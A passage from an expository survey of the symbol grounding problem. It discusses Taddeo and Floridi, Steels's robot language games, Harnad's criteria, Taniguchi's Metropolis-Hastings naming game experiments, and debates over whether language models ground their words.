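The fourth step requires the robot to use its symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi appealed to Hebb's rule, the neuroscience principle that connections grow stronger with use, to explain how it could learn this without help. If a symbol happens to occur with one state more often than with others, the pairing becomes stable. They used simulated evolution to explain why a robot would follow this rule. Some parts of the simulated environment give extra energy to agents that form stable pairings, and these agents spread.

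Taddeo and Floridi put physical grounding before social grounding, so their agents begin to communicate only after they have grounded their symbols. In one scenario, agents have to feed and hide from three kinds of predator. An agent that hides when it hears another's warning is more likely to survive, and it learns to connect the warning with its own state when hiding. Taddeo and Floridi contrast this account with Wittgenstein's view that meaning arises from shared use.

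Taddeo and Floridi's appeal to evolution is hard to reconcile with their earlier review. When Sun suggested that evolution could give his agents the abilities they needed, they objected that the programmer would choose the formula for survival. In their own proposal, the environment selects, but somebody still has to decide that a simulated environment rewards stable pairings. This would be less of a problem for a theory about animals, since nobody designed their environment.

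Taddeo and Floridi say that goal-directed behaviour needs no meanings, and give the example of sunflowers turning towards the sun. According to Müller, either FOTOC is trying to achieve something, in which case its goal needs explaining, or it merely reacts as a sunflower does, in which case its states mean nothing.

Another objection is that FOTOC's symbols cannot misrepresent anything. A forager that marks a harmless tree as poisonous has made a mistake, but FOTOC's symbol stands for whatever state produces it. If the second machine cannot tell left turns from right turns, the symbol just means "turning", so a right turn is never mislabelled as a left one. The link between symbols and states is so loose that almost any pairing would do, and it is hard to see what use the symbols are to the robot. Mistakes become possible once agents warn each other about predators, because an agent that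 hides at the wrong moment goes hungry. But according to Taddeo and Floridi, the symbols already have their meanings by then. It seems more plausible that they acquire meanings only when an agent can use them wrongly.

### Whether anything matters to the robot

Tom Ziemke and Noel Sharkey argued in 2001 that a robot's symbols lack meaning because nothing matters to the robot itself. An animal has to keep itself alive, so food and danger matter to it whether or not anyone is watching. Vogt discussed a similar criticism, that any purpose a robot's symbols have comes from the designer or an observer, because people design robots whereas evolution and growth shape animals. Müller asks of the language games, "success to whom?" He also cites Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who hold that such robots have no desires because they have no life to lose.

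Steels partly agrees. He says a feature is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival, work or social relations, which is why he insisted on a task. But when a robot fails at the colour game, the only consequence is a slightly lower score on one of its links.

Mistakes have greater consequences for other simulated agents. Cangelosi describes a population that had to tell edible mushrooms from toadstools, in which agents that ate toadstools had fewer descendants. The programmer decided that toadstools were harmful, but within the simulation the agents' categories affected whether their line continued. A physical robot that had to find its own charging station could be in a similar position. Mistaking a lamp for the station would leave it without power, which would be bad for its functioning whatever an observer thought.

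A critic could say that the robot still would not care about losing power. That objection would be about feeling, and no improvement to the game would answer it. The critic could instead say that only a living body that maintains itself can have concerns. This claim would rule out meaning in any machine made of ordinary parts, however it behaved, and would need a separate argument.

Few words matter to their speakers the way "poison" does. People learn the names of clouds for pleasure, and these names are as well grounded as "food". But people, unlike the colour robots, have many connected interests, some of them urgent, within which an idle interest in clouds makes sense. The objection is therefore stronger against a robot that plays only one game than against robots in general.

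### From names to a language

In April 2010, a newsletter on autonomous mental development from the engineers' association IEEE printed a debate on Steels's claim. Cangelosi opened it, and Harnad, Steels, Cowley, Müller and the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman were among those who replied. A longer version, *Research Commentaries on Cangelosi's "Solutions and Open Challenges"* (Harnad, Steels and colleagues, 2011), appeared in a journal with 15 commentators, including Belpaeme and several other roboticists.

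Cangelosi agreed with Steels that robots could link symbols to things by themselves and that groups could develop shared words. But he judged that the step from separate labels to a system of related symbols "has not really been solved at all". A few models had produced simple combinations of words. Other models gave their agents ready-made grammatical and semantic categories, which grounded agents should develop for themselves. He asked why, if the problem was solved, nobody had built a robot that learns language as children do.

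The open challenges he listed included abstract words such as "beauty" and "time", and function words such as "if", "to" and "the". The discrimination game creates a category when an agent needs to tell one object from others in view, so it has no obvious way to produce "if", which does not describe how an object looks. Harnad's 1990 account does not help, because it adds a few logical words to the grounded names without explaining how an agent would ground those words.

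Steels also listed tense, mood and the roles things play in events as topics for further experiments. He treats these as work for after the problem is solved, whereas Cangelosi treats them as part of the problem. Cangelosi's view is closer to the original question, since Harnad asked about symbol systems, whose tokens combine by rules. Steels also limited his claim to what he called groundable symbols, which excludes words like "serendipity". He can therefore claim at most to have solved the problem for names of things an agent can perceive.

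Combining names can extend a vocabulary much further than this. *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (Harnad, 1993) defines a "peekaboo unicorn" as a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone tries to observe it. Nobody could ever confirm that one exists, yet Harnad considers the term as firmly grounded as "zebra", provided that the words in the definition are grounded. To use the definition, a robot would need the step that Cangelosi says is missing, because it would also have to understand "vanishes", "whenever" and how the parts of the sentence fit together.

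### Grounded symbols and understanding

Harnad's own standard for a solution is much more demanding than success in a game. In *Symbol Grounding Problem*, his contribution to the newsletter debate, Harnad (2010) imagines a toy robot with two symbols, "go" and "stop", that moves until it bumps into something and then stops. Its symbols are connected to the world without an interpreter, so it counts as grounded, but only trivially. Harnad therefore wanted the symbols, the things they refer to and the robot's abilities all to be non-trivial.

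Harnad described the goal in 1993 as a robot version of the Turing test. In the usual test, a machine has to match a person in written conversation. Harnad's version also requires it to match what people can do with the things their words refer to, such as recognising, sorting and handling them. He argued that little can be concluded from small models, because many mechanisms could reproduce a small part of what people do, but far fewer could reproduce all of it.

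By this standard the colour robots are toys, though much better ones than the go/stop robot. But the standard is too high to mark where grounding begins, because a two-year-old cannot match an adult's abilities either, and Harnad presumably would not call the child's words ungrounded. Grounding seems to be a matter of degree between the go/stop robot and a human adult, and Steels's robots have some of it.

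Harnad's 1993 account also differs from Steels's on whether a symbol's history matters. On Harnad's account, a grounded robot that produces "the cat is on the mat" interacts with the cat and the mat in ways that fit the sentence, and it will go on picking out cats whatever anyone takes its words to mean. This describes what the robot can do now, whereas Steels disqualified Shakey because of where its meanings came from.

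Because Steels's laboratory had few robots, his team often saved an agent's complete state and loaded it into another body. Suppose a programmer happened to write exactly the same state by hand. The two robots would name the same colours, make the same mistakes and learn equally well from later games. Steels would have to say that only the robot with the saved state has meanings of its own, but if grounding is an ability, both robots have it. How a robot got its state still matters for explaining how symbols could arise where there were none. The language games explain this for simple names, and Shakey does not.

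None of this settles whether a robot understands its words. Harnad stressed that grounding is not meaning, and that nobody can prove it is necessary or sufficient for meaning. He was only betting that a robot that matched us in everything would have a mind. This is a large concession, because in 1990 he had asked how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system. If grounded symbols might lack intrinsic meaning, solving the grounding problem completely could leave that question open.

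Searle thought a machine would fail because a mind's ability to be about things probably depends on the biochemistry of the brain, as lactation and photosynthesis depend on their own biochemistry. Müller makes a similar point against Steels, saying that a model of lactation does not produce milk. Steels answers that even photosynthesis can take place in different materials, and that what matters in such cases is how the parts of a system work together. He compares this to money, which works because of laws, conventions and trust, and which kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira.

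Money does not depend on a particular material, but it works only among people who already have beliefs and intentions, so it cannot show that a system could acquire these by being organised in the right way. The colour robots, unlike coins, maintain their conventions without people. But their success rate cannot show whether they understand the words, because Searle could work through their programs by hand without understanding the words himself, as he imagined doing with the Chinese stories.

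## Was the original problem ill-posed?

Steels thought that roboticists had solved the symbol grounding problem and Taddeo and Floridi disagreed, but both sides accepted Harnad's question. In their 2015 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues argued that no clear solution had appeared in 25 years because the problem was ill-posed. They thought Harnad had taken a mistaken idea of symbols from the theory he was criticising.

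In mathematics, following Jacques Hadamard, a problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Otherwise it is ill-posed. Working out an object's shape from a photograph is ill-posed because many objects could have produced the same photograph, though people manage it by making assumptions about what objects are usually like. Harnad's question does not fit this definition because he wanted an explanation, not a value calculated from data. When his critics call it ill-posed, they mean more loosely that it rests on a false assumption, uses "symbol" in two senses, or has too many possible answers.

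### An assumption taken from the other side

According to Taniguchi and colleagues, the physical symbol system hypothesis led AI researchers and roboticists to think of a symbol as a discrete item in memory that matches one word. This view comes from formal logic, which treats the world as already divided into distinct things and symbols as fixed and the same for everyone. They compare it to engineers' habit of treating complicated systems as if they were linear. Researchers solved many problems with the approximation but forgot that it was an approximation.

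They list features of human symbols that the approximation hides. A symbol has no meaning unless something grounds or interprets it. No society has an objectively correct symbol system that a designer could write down in advance. The representations in one person's mind also differ from the system that the society shares. In their view, Harnad addressed the need for grounding and almost completely ignored the other features.

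In their 2018 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues added that Harnad had treated the words people exchange and the tokens in their minds as the same thing. They consider this wrong because the brain more likely works with continuous, distributed states, such as patterns of activity across many neurons.

Harnad's 1990 paper supports this complaint. He describes the representation of a zebra as just the symbol string "horse & stripes". One person could say this string to another, and on his account the hearer would then have the same string in mind. If words and inner states differ, he also needs to explain how the speaker gets from an inner state to the words, and how the hearer gets from the words to an inner state that may not match the speaker's. Vogt's LEGO robots showed that these steps can be complicated, since one word often linked several categories that a robot had formed for the same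 light.

The complaint that Harnad ignored social change is weaker, because it shows that his account is incomplete, not that his question is meaningless. A physicist who ignores friction when working out how a ball rolls down a slope is still asking a sensible question. Harnad could also add some kinds of change to his account quite easily. If a community gave horses a new name, its members would only have to attach the name to the filter they already had. Changes in a word's category are harder to explain. "Phone" once referred to a device with a handset and a dial, and now usually refers to a flat piece of glass. People's filters changed because they began using the word for new things, not because their senses had made a mistake about phones. Harnad has no explanation of this kind of change.

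### Two meanings of "symbol"

In his 2008 chapter, Steels blamed the long debate partly on confusion over the word "symbol". In programming languages such as LISP, a symbol is an address in the computer's memory that points to a record. The record contains a name for people to read and perhaps a value, a function definition and a list of properties. Steels called these c-symbols, for computer science. He called the words and other signs that people use m-symbols, because they carry meaning. AI researchers adopted the word "symbol" in the late 1950s, and when philosophers and psychologists later read about c-symbols, many took them to be m-symbols. Steels thought this was "probably the greatest terminological confusion in the history of science".

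The symbols in a computer program, which Steels calls c-symbols, differ a great deal from the symbols people use. If a programmer replaces the c-symbol HORSE with G47 throughout a program, the program will run as before. People's symbols have many more connections. In one of Steels's examples, a dinner guest asks for "the Bordeaux", and the hearer gets from the city to the wine made there, and from the wine to the bottle on the table. Steels calls all of a person's links between words, concepts and things a semiotic network. He thinks no two people have the same one, although they adjust their networks when they misunderstand each other. If someone asks for wine and receives vinegar, both learn that the bottles are easy to confuse.

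Steels also points out that a programmer can write a neural network in LISP. Using c-symbols therefore does not commit a programmer to any theory of how people think, and critics who rejected AI because they thought otherwise had misunderstood it.

The distinction does not show that Harnad was confused. He set out eight criteria for a symbol system, warned that weakening them would leave only a metaphor that probably differs from speaker to speaker, and said he would use "symbol" only in this formal sense. In Steels's terms, he was asking what must be added to something like c-symbols to get m-symbols, and he could not have asked this without distinguishing them. The program that runs equally well with HORSE or G47 illustrates his problem well. Someone who concluded from the name HORSE that the program knew about horses would be confused.

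Taniguchi and colleagues apply Steels's distinction to robotics, matching c-symbols with a robot's internal representations and m-symbols with the symbols of human society. They recommend that roboticists start from m-symbols, because a robot that lives with people will have to deal with people's symbols. The advice is sensible, but a robot's internal representations match c-symbols only loosely. The group's own work on robots that form categories from sight, touch and sound shows that learned categories need not resemble LISP symbols at all.

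### Too many answers

The remaining objection is that many groundings fit the same evidence. Quine made this point about interpreting another speaker, but it also applies to an agent's own categories. Suppose a robot has seen horses, dogs and chairs, and has learned to say "horse" only for the horses. Its category might be "animal taller than a metre" or "animal with a mane". Both fit everything it has seen, though a cow, which is tall but has no mane, would distinguish them. If the problem is to find the single meaning of the robot's word, it may have no solution.

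This charge comes closest to Hadamard's definition, because the solution would not be unique. But Harnad never claimed there was a unique solution. He wrote of "our underdetermined world", in which we could confuse an endless number of categories, and regarded the features his network finds as provisional.

People also narrow the possible meanings of a symbol, much as they narrow the possible scenes a photograph could show. Their senses and needs make some differences more noticeable or important than others. Other people correct them, which is one reason to think that physical grounding benefits from social grounding. These constraints don't leave exactly one meaning, but they can leave few enough for people to understand each other.

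Underdetermination is a problem for Harnad's word "intrinsic" if the word implies that the contents of one head settle exactly what a symbol means. But Harnad also relied on a system's ability to deal with the things its symbols refer to, which he held "fixes" their interpretation. How the robot would behave towards cows would then count as well as how it behaves towards horses, even before it has met a cow.

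### What is left of the question

Anyone who rejects the physical symbol system hypothesis agrees with Harnad's main conclusion that thinking cannot be *only* symbol manipulation. To argue for this using the grounding problem, he had to accept his opponents' idea of a symbol for the sake of argument and show that it leads to trouble. His own design has no separate level of symbols, and he doubted that anyone should want one, because reaching it would mean detaching the symbols from their meanings.

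Harnad did keep part of his opponents' theory. He held that once a person has a set of grounded names, all the other sentences of a language come from combining symbols. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore do disagree with him about whether thoughts consist of strings of discrete symbols. But that claim is part of his answer, and one can reject it and still ask how symbols get their meaning.

The question also arises for representations that are not strings of symbols. Vera's vision network turned every photograph into a list of 384 numbers. Suppose someone gives you thousands of these lists without telling you where they came from. You could sort them into groups by similarity, but you could not learn from the numbers alone that one group came from frogs. Much like a person with only a Chinese dictionary, you would know how the items relate to one another but not what any of them is about.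 Researchers now ask the same question about the numbers inside language models.

Harnad thought the connection between sensory representations and objects was no mystery, because it is purely causal. But a camera image is also causally connected to its object, and he agreed that it does not mean anything. So meaning must require something besides a causal connection.

In a 2015 paper arguing that no solution could meet Taddeo and Floridi's condition, Müller concluded that the only sensible grounding problem is how to explain, and reproduce in artificial agents, the behavioural ability and function of meaning. On this version, a list of numbers is about frogs if an agent uses it to do things that depend on frogs, such as finding them, avoiding them or telling someone where they are. The criticisms above do not affect this version, because it does not depend on whether the representation is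 a string of symbols, whether "symbol" has two senses, or whether the agent's category of frogs has perfectly sharp edges.

Müller's version leaves out whether the agent understands anything in Searle's sense, so someone persuaded by the Chinese room will object that it omits the hard part of the problem. But Harnad's own tests were a formal one and a behavioural one, and he described his scheme as still in the spirit of behaviourism, so the two versions are closer than his talk of intrinsic meaning suggests.

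### From grounding to emergence

In 2018, Taniguchi and colleagues proposed replacing the symbol grounding problem with the symbol emergence problem. Harnad had asked how to connect an existing set of symbols to the world. They ask instead how agents that start without symbols form a shared system of them, how newcomers learn it, and how it changes. They use Peirce's idea of a symbol as a process in which somebody interprets a sign, so the same sign can mean different things to different people or at different times.

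This wider problem also includes finding the forms of the words, which Harnad could take for granted. A symbol system comes with separate tokens, but speech is a continuous stream of sound, and a child has to find the words in it. The 2015 survey describes several kinds of clue, including the speaker's stresses and pauses, the things present when the child hears the sounds, and how often some sounds follow others. In "pretty baby", for example, the syllable "pre" is usually followed by "ty", but many different syllables can follow "ty", so a word probably ends there. In experiments by the psychologist Jenny Saffran and colleagues, eight-month-old infants found words in fluent speech from this clue alone.

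Robots can do some of this too. A system by Deb Roy and colleagues learned words from raw sound and images without transcription, although it made mistakes. Naoto Iwahashi's LCore system combined speech, vision and touch to learn units of sound, words, concepts of objects, movements and some grammar from its interactions with people. Taniguchi and colleagues say that finding words is much harder when a program also mishears individual sounds, as a beginner does.

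*Collective predictive coding hypothesis* (Taniguchi, 2024) proposes a single theory of symbol emergence. It builds on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its model of the world when a prediction is wrong. Taniguchi extends this from one brain to a group. Each person perceives only a small part of the world. When people name things for each other, they combine what they have perceived into a system of signs that helps all of them predict what they will perceive next. For example, a person who hears that there is an apple in the bag can expect something firm and sweet. Taniguchi compares each person in the group to one of the senses in a body.

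The collective predictive coding hypothesis is that symbol systems, especially language, emerge to make the experiences of a society's members as predictable as possible. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025), a later paper on the hypothesis, describes influence in both directions between shared symbols and individual experience. People use a shared symbol to form expectations about what they will perceive when they understand a word, and they move from their own experience towards the shared symbol when they name something they perceive.

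This claim is very broad, since people also use language to joke, promise, lie and pray. Most of the evidence for it comes from a much narrower mechanism, a naming game for two agents.

### A naming game without feedback

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) set out the general form of the Metropolis-Hastings naming game in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*. In Steels's guessing game, the agents find out after each round whether the hearer guessed correctly. Taniguchi and colleagues thought this unrealistic for children, who seldom receive such corrections, so they assumed joint attention instead.

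1. Two agents look at the same object, and both know that they do. Each forms its own percept, which is its internal state after perceiving the object from its own position.
2. The speaker chooses a word at random, but is more likely to choose words that fit its percept well.
3. The hearer compares this word with the one it currently uses for the object, and either adopts the new word or keeps the old one.
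4. After the agents have gone through all the objects, the hearer adjusts its categories to suit the words it now uses. Then the agents swap roles.

The hearer adopts the new word with probability

min(1, p(*z* | new word) / p(*z* | current word)).

Here *z* is the hearer's own percept, and p(*z* | word) is the probability of that percept if the word is the right one, judged by the hearer's own categories. Suppose this probability is 0.2 for the new word and 0.5 for the current one. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the hearer switches 40 percent of the time. If the two probabilities were swapped, the ratio would be 2.5, and the hearer would always switch.

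It may seem odd that the hearer ignores how confident the speaker is. To see why it can, imagine an observer who could look into both agents' minds and see the speaker's percept *s* as well as *z*. The model assumes that, once we know the right word, neither percept tells us anything more about the other. The observer would then judge each word *w* by

p(*w* | *s*, *z*) ∝ p(*w* | *s*) × p(*z* | *w*),

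where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the speaker's evidence and the second is the hearer's.

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is a standard statistical method for producing samples from a distribution like this one. It proposes a change, and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much better the new value is. It also corrects for the fact that some values are proposed more often than others. In the naming game the speaker makes the proposals, so the ratio is

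[p(new | *s*, *z*) × p(current | *s*)] / [p(current | *s*, *z*) × p(new | *s*)].

If we replace each of the observer's judgements by its two factors, we get

[p(new | *s*) × p(*z* | new) × p(current | *s*)] / [p(current | *s*) × p(*z* | current) × p(new | *s*)].

Both p(new | *s*) and p(current | *s*) now appear in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, leaving p(*z* | new) / p(*z* | current). The speaker's evidence already determined which words the speaker was likely to say, so a hearer that used this evidence again would count it twice.

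Suppose there are only two words, "wabo" and "tilu", and the speaker's percept makes it say "wabo" 80 percent of the time and "tilu" 20 percent. The hearer's percept has probability 0.2 given "wabo" and 0.5 given "tilu", as before. Under the rule, the observer would score "wabo" at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and "tilu" at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which gives "wabo" a probability of 0.16 / 0.26, or about 62 percent.

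The hearer in the game cannot do this calculation, because it does not know the speaker's percept. When it is using "tilu", it hears "wabo" 80 percent of the time and accepts it 40 percent of the time, so it switches in 32 percent of rounds. When it is using "wabo", it hears "tilu" 20 percent of the time and always accepts it, so it switches back in 20 percent of rounds. In the long run it uses "wabo" in 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.20) of rounds, which is again about 62 percent. A hearer that accepted every word would use "wabo" 80 percent of the time, ignoring its own evidence. One that ignored the speaker would use it about 29 percent of the time, if it had no other reason to prefer either word.

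Taniguchi and colleagues proved that this holds in general, and that it would still hold if the agents never swapped roles. They call the game decentralised Bayesian inference because the two agents together reach the conclusion their combined evidence supports, although neither can see the other's evidence. The proof is about the long run, so it does not show that agents will settle on words quickly. It also requires the agents to attend to the same object and use the same list of possible words.

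### Tests with pictures

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues tried the game on two image collections, one of 10,000 handwritten digits and one of 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable. One agent saw each image upright, the other saw it rotated, and neither received any labels. The table gives two measures from ten runs. Grouping is 1 if an agent's words group the images exactly by kind and about 0 if the grouping is random. Agreement is 1 if the two agents always use the same word and about 0 if they match only by chance.

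| How the hearer responded | Digits: grouping | Digits: agreement | Fruit: grouping | Fruit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected by the rule | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Accepted everything | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Heard nothing | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| One program saw both agents' percepts | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

Each pair of numbers gives the results for the two agents. By talking, agents that used the rule learned to sort the images better than either could alone, and about as well as a program with access to both agents. Agents that accepted everything did worse because they also adopted each other's early mistakes. On the fruit, they did worse than if they had not talked at all. Agents that used the rule could also run the process backwards to produce a recognisable picture of a fruit from its word.

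A rotated picture contains nearly the same information as an upright one, so the agents did not really have different experiences to combine. The benefit probably came from combining the outputs of two networks that made different errors. The experimenters also gave the agents ten words for ten kinds of thing, so the agents did not have to learn how many kinds there were.

In a more recent experiment, the agents' views did differ. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, represented 256 objects in four groups as points in a three-dimensional space and gave each agent a different two-dimensional view of them. Each agent first sorted the objects privately. Over 16 runs, agents that used the rule did better on average than agents that accepted everything or did not communicate, both at recovering the four groups and at agreeing on words. In another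 test, two agents saw ten scanned objects from different camera angles, and the rule again beat accepting everything. A program with access to both agents' percepts produced more agreement on words than the rule did, but the researchers detected no difference in how well the two methods grouped the objects. They tested the agents only on views from the training set, so the experiment does not show whether the words would apply to new things.

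Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa also asked why joint attention should make a shared word useful. Suppose half the fruit in a shop are apples and half are lemons, and each of two agents sees an apple as reddish nine times out of ten but a lemon only once in ten. If the agents look at different fruit, both will have a reddish impression 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, of the time. If they look at the same fruit, both will have one 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41 percent, of the time. Looking at the same fruit therefore correlates their private impressions before they have any words. A word for the kind of fruit can then capture much of this correlation, but not all of it, because apples also differ in ripeness, which affects what both agents see.

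This calculation assumes that the agents are attending to the same object and that the world divides into a fixed number of kinds. Taniguchi and colleagues state these assumptions and acknowledge that private observations do not single out one way of dividing the world. The choice of division is therefore still underdetermined. The game helps two agents choose the same division, but other pairs might choose a different one.

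The researchers also ran the game in groups of up to 16 agents, and it again improved the sorting compared with no communication. But in this test they gave all agents the same initial labels, taken from one agent's sorting, so it was a less demanding test of agreement than the Talking Heads experiment, in which nearly 2,000 agents began with nothing in common.

Two papers extend the game from objects to emotions. *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes two agents that attend to the same object, react to it in their own ways, and develop signs for emotions without feedback. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026) combines this kind of communication with a model of how an agent regulates its own body. Emotion words are a natural next step because two people can both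 attend to what caused a fear, even though nobody can point to another person's fear.

### Do people accept words this way?

If people follow the rule, they should accept a partner's word more often when it fits what they see better than their own word does. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, tested this with ten pairs of people. The partners sat in separate rooms and sorted 15 coloured circles into categories named A to E. They took turns naming a circle, and the hearer pressed a button to accept or reject the name. The researchers estimated each person's categories from how they sorted the circles, then calculated how likely someone following the rule would be to accept each name.

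People accepted a name more often when the rule favoured it. The best-fitting straight line for their acceptance rate was 0.51 × (the rule's probability) + 0.48, so a person would accept about 99 percent of the names that the rule was certain to accept, but also nearly half of those it was certain to reject. The rule still predicted people's choices better overall than four alternatives, including accepting names at a constant rate and considering only how well the new name fitted. It predicted 14 of the 20 people better than the constant rate did, and four worse.

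The evidence supports a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that people's behaviour follows the algorithm. Any theory in which people consider whether a name suits what they see would predict that they accept suitable names more often. They also accepted many unsuitable names, possibly out of politeness or because they were told to cooperate, and the algorithm's rule includes neither factor. A stricter test would compare the rule with other ways of judging a name's fit, assuming the same general willingness to agree for each.

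In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) then paired people with a computer agent. Each pair sorted ten notched circles into three overlapping categories. The person saw each circle's brightness, size and notch angle, while the computer received its brightness and colour, so neither had enough information to sort the circles correctly alone. Over 200 exchanges, the computer either used the rule to decide whether to accept the person's suggestions, always accepted them or always rejected them. The analysis included 69 people, each assigned to one kind of computer partner.

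The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well the computer's names matched those a program would choose if it had both sets of observations. The computer scored 0.77 when it used the rule, 0.72 when it always accepted and 0.47 when it always rejected. The rule was clearly better than rejecting everything, but not significantly better than accepting everything. The people's scores did not differ significantly between the three groups.

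The experiment shows that a computer can learn from a person without seeing what the person sees, but it gives little reason to prefer the rule to simply copying the person. This may be because the people sorted the circles much better than the computer did at the start, so the computer lost little by copying them. In the tests with digits and fruit, both agents started with equally little knowledge, and copying did much more harm. With 20 to 26 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

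People's choices fitted the rule somewhat better than in the earlier experiment. They accepted about 20 percent of the names that should always be rejected under the rule and 85 percent of those that should always be accepted. The exchanges improved the computer's names, but its private categories ended up much the same however it treated the person's suggestions. Okumura and colleagues conclude that the shared names combined information from both partners. Vera similarly found that agents could agree on words without much change to their categories.

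### An answer or a different question

The naming game explains fairly well how two agents with different experiences could arrive at shared words without anyone telling them what the words mean. Harnad did not ask this question in 1990, and it is closer to the social grounding that he left out.

The game also produces less than Harnad meant by a symbol system. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game*, which extends the game to more than two agents, defines a symbol system as a set of signs and their probable relationship to objects. For Harnad this would be only an inert taxonomy, since an agent that has agreed on a word for pineapples still cannot say "this is not a pineapple". Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues suggest extending the game to sequences of words, and Okumura and colleagues leave open whether anything like grammar could arise from the game.

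The game contributes something to Harnad's question. The agents in the fruit experiment can sort new evidence under a word and produce a picture from the word. They connect the word to the look of a pineapple, regardless of how the researchers interpret their output. By Müller's standard, the word has a function because it helps an agent predict what it will see. But nothing else depends on whether the prediction is right. In Taniguchi's theory, shared symbols help a society adapt to its surroundings, but the only surroundings the agents in these experiments have are a collection of pictures.

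*Atom as an Agent* (2026) applies the same mathematics to physics, comparing a shared word with the overall magnetisation of a material, which summarises the behaviour of many atoms. A theory can be useful in both fields without implying that atoms are speakers. But the equations cannot be what gives a word its meaning, because they also describe magnets, which don't mean anything. Something else must distinguish speakers from atoms, such as their ability to perceive things, act on them and be wrong about them.

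Symbol emergence theory relies on the agents' percepts already being about particular things. The hearer judges each word by *z*, its percept of an apple, and the model's designers have already decided that *z* is a percept of the apple and not of its colour or the light in the room. Harnad's problem was to explain how an inner state comes to be about one thing rather than another. Symbol emergence makes that problem part of a larger one, so explaining the larger one still requires solving it.

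## Do language models, and robots run by them, have either kind of grounding?

Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary, or even from all of Chinese literature. Language models have since come close to testing this claim. A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The leading models now converse fluently in Chinese and many other languages, and some also take in images and control robots. Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to grounding, partly because some mean grounding in perception and others mean grounding in social practice.

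### Learning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what people use them to communicate. In their example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually takes one person's place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

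But the octopus had learned from only two people's messages. A language model's training text includes many accounts of bear attacks, and the model can give sensible advice about them. Bender and Koller could answer that the model is only rearranging what people wrote. That may be true, but their argument would then no longer depend on a failure that anyone can observe.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise a result by Merrill and colleagues. A learner can use the assertions in text to work out which expressions have the same value. This can be enough to emulate meaning if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If the value depends on context, as it does for "here" and "yesterday", the task can become uncomputable, meaning no program could always do it. This limits what a learner can guarantee, but people don't interpret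 every sentence correctly either.

Harnad also argued in *Language writ large* that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes, because it has no direct sensorimotor connection to the things its words refer to. He said its abilities had surprised him, and suggested that it is helped by regularities in language that appear only at a very large scale. In his older terms, the model has acquired all its categories by theft and none by toil. Its success makes fluency much weaker evidence that a speaker's words are grounded, but it does not refute his dictionary argument, which was about meaning, not fluency.

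### Grounding borrowed from authors

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who had already grounded their words.

- Perceptual grounding comes from sensing and acting. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow and felt how cold it is.
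- Causal-informational grounding is a reliable channel from the world to a representation. The author of an encyclopedia article about Paris may have visited the city, or may have read documents by people who had.
- Normative-social grounding comes from taking part in a community that gives and asks for reasons. Other people can ask the author to justify a claim and can hold the author responsible for it.

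The first two aspects belong mainly to physical grounding, and the third to social grounding. On this account, a model learns only that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and the reader connects the sentence to the city.

Floridi and colleagues also give a formal test of when a model's answers are reliable. For a situation *h*, let P_AI(*h*) be the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer, and let P_human(*h*) be the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The answer is sound if

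P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

meaning that every claim in the first set is also in the second. An airline's chatbot fails this test if it states the correct refund policy and adds an invented one. A payment company's chatbot also fails if it correctly answers a question about programming, because its designated sources cover only customer service.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that such failures are inevitable in a system without grounding. The second example counts against this, because a well-grounded employee who answered the programming question would fail in the same way. The test measures agreement with a chosen body of sources, which is useful but separate from grounding.

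The argument made by Floridi and colleagues is most convincing for models trained only on text. Most people also learned the capital of France from others, but they had already grounded many words by perception, which a text-only model has not done. The argument is less convincing for machines with sensors. Floridi and colleagues say that a camera image is still a representation made by people and their devices, and that even a robot processes representations and lacks human experience. But the human eye also turns light into signals, which the brain then processes. If grounding requires experience itself, nothing a robot could do would count as evidence of it. Harnad distinguished grounding from experience, and allowed that a robot might pick out everything its words refer to without experiencing anything.

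### Reference without a body

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call their version of the question the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than the discrete symbols Harnad discussed. Floridi and colleagues report that the two philosophers distinguish five kinds of grounding: sensorimotor, communicative, epistemic, relational and referential. The kind they consider central is referential grounding, the ability to pick out particular things in the world.

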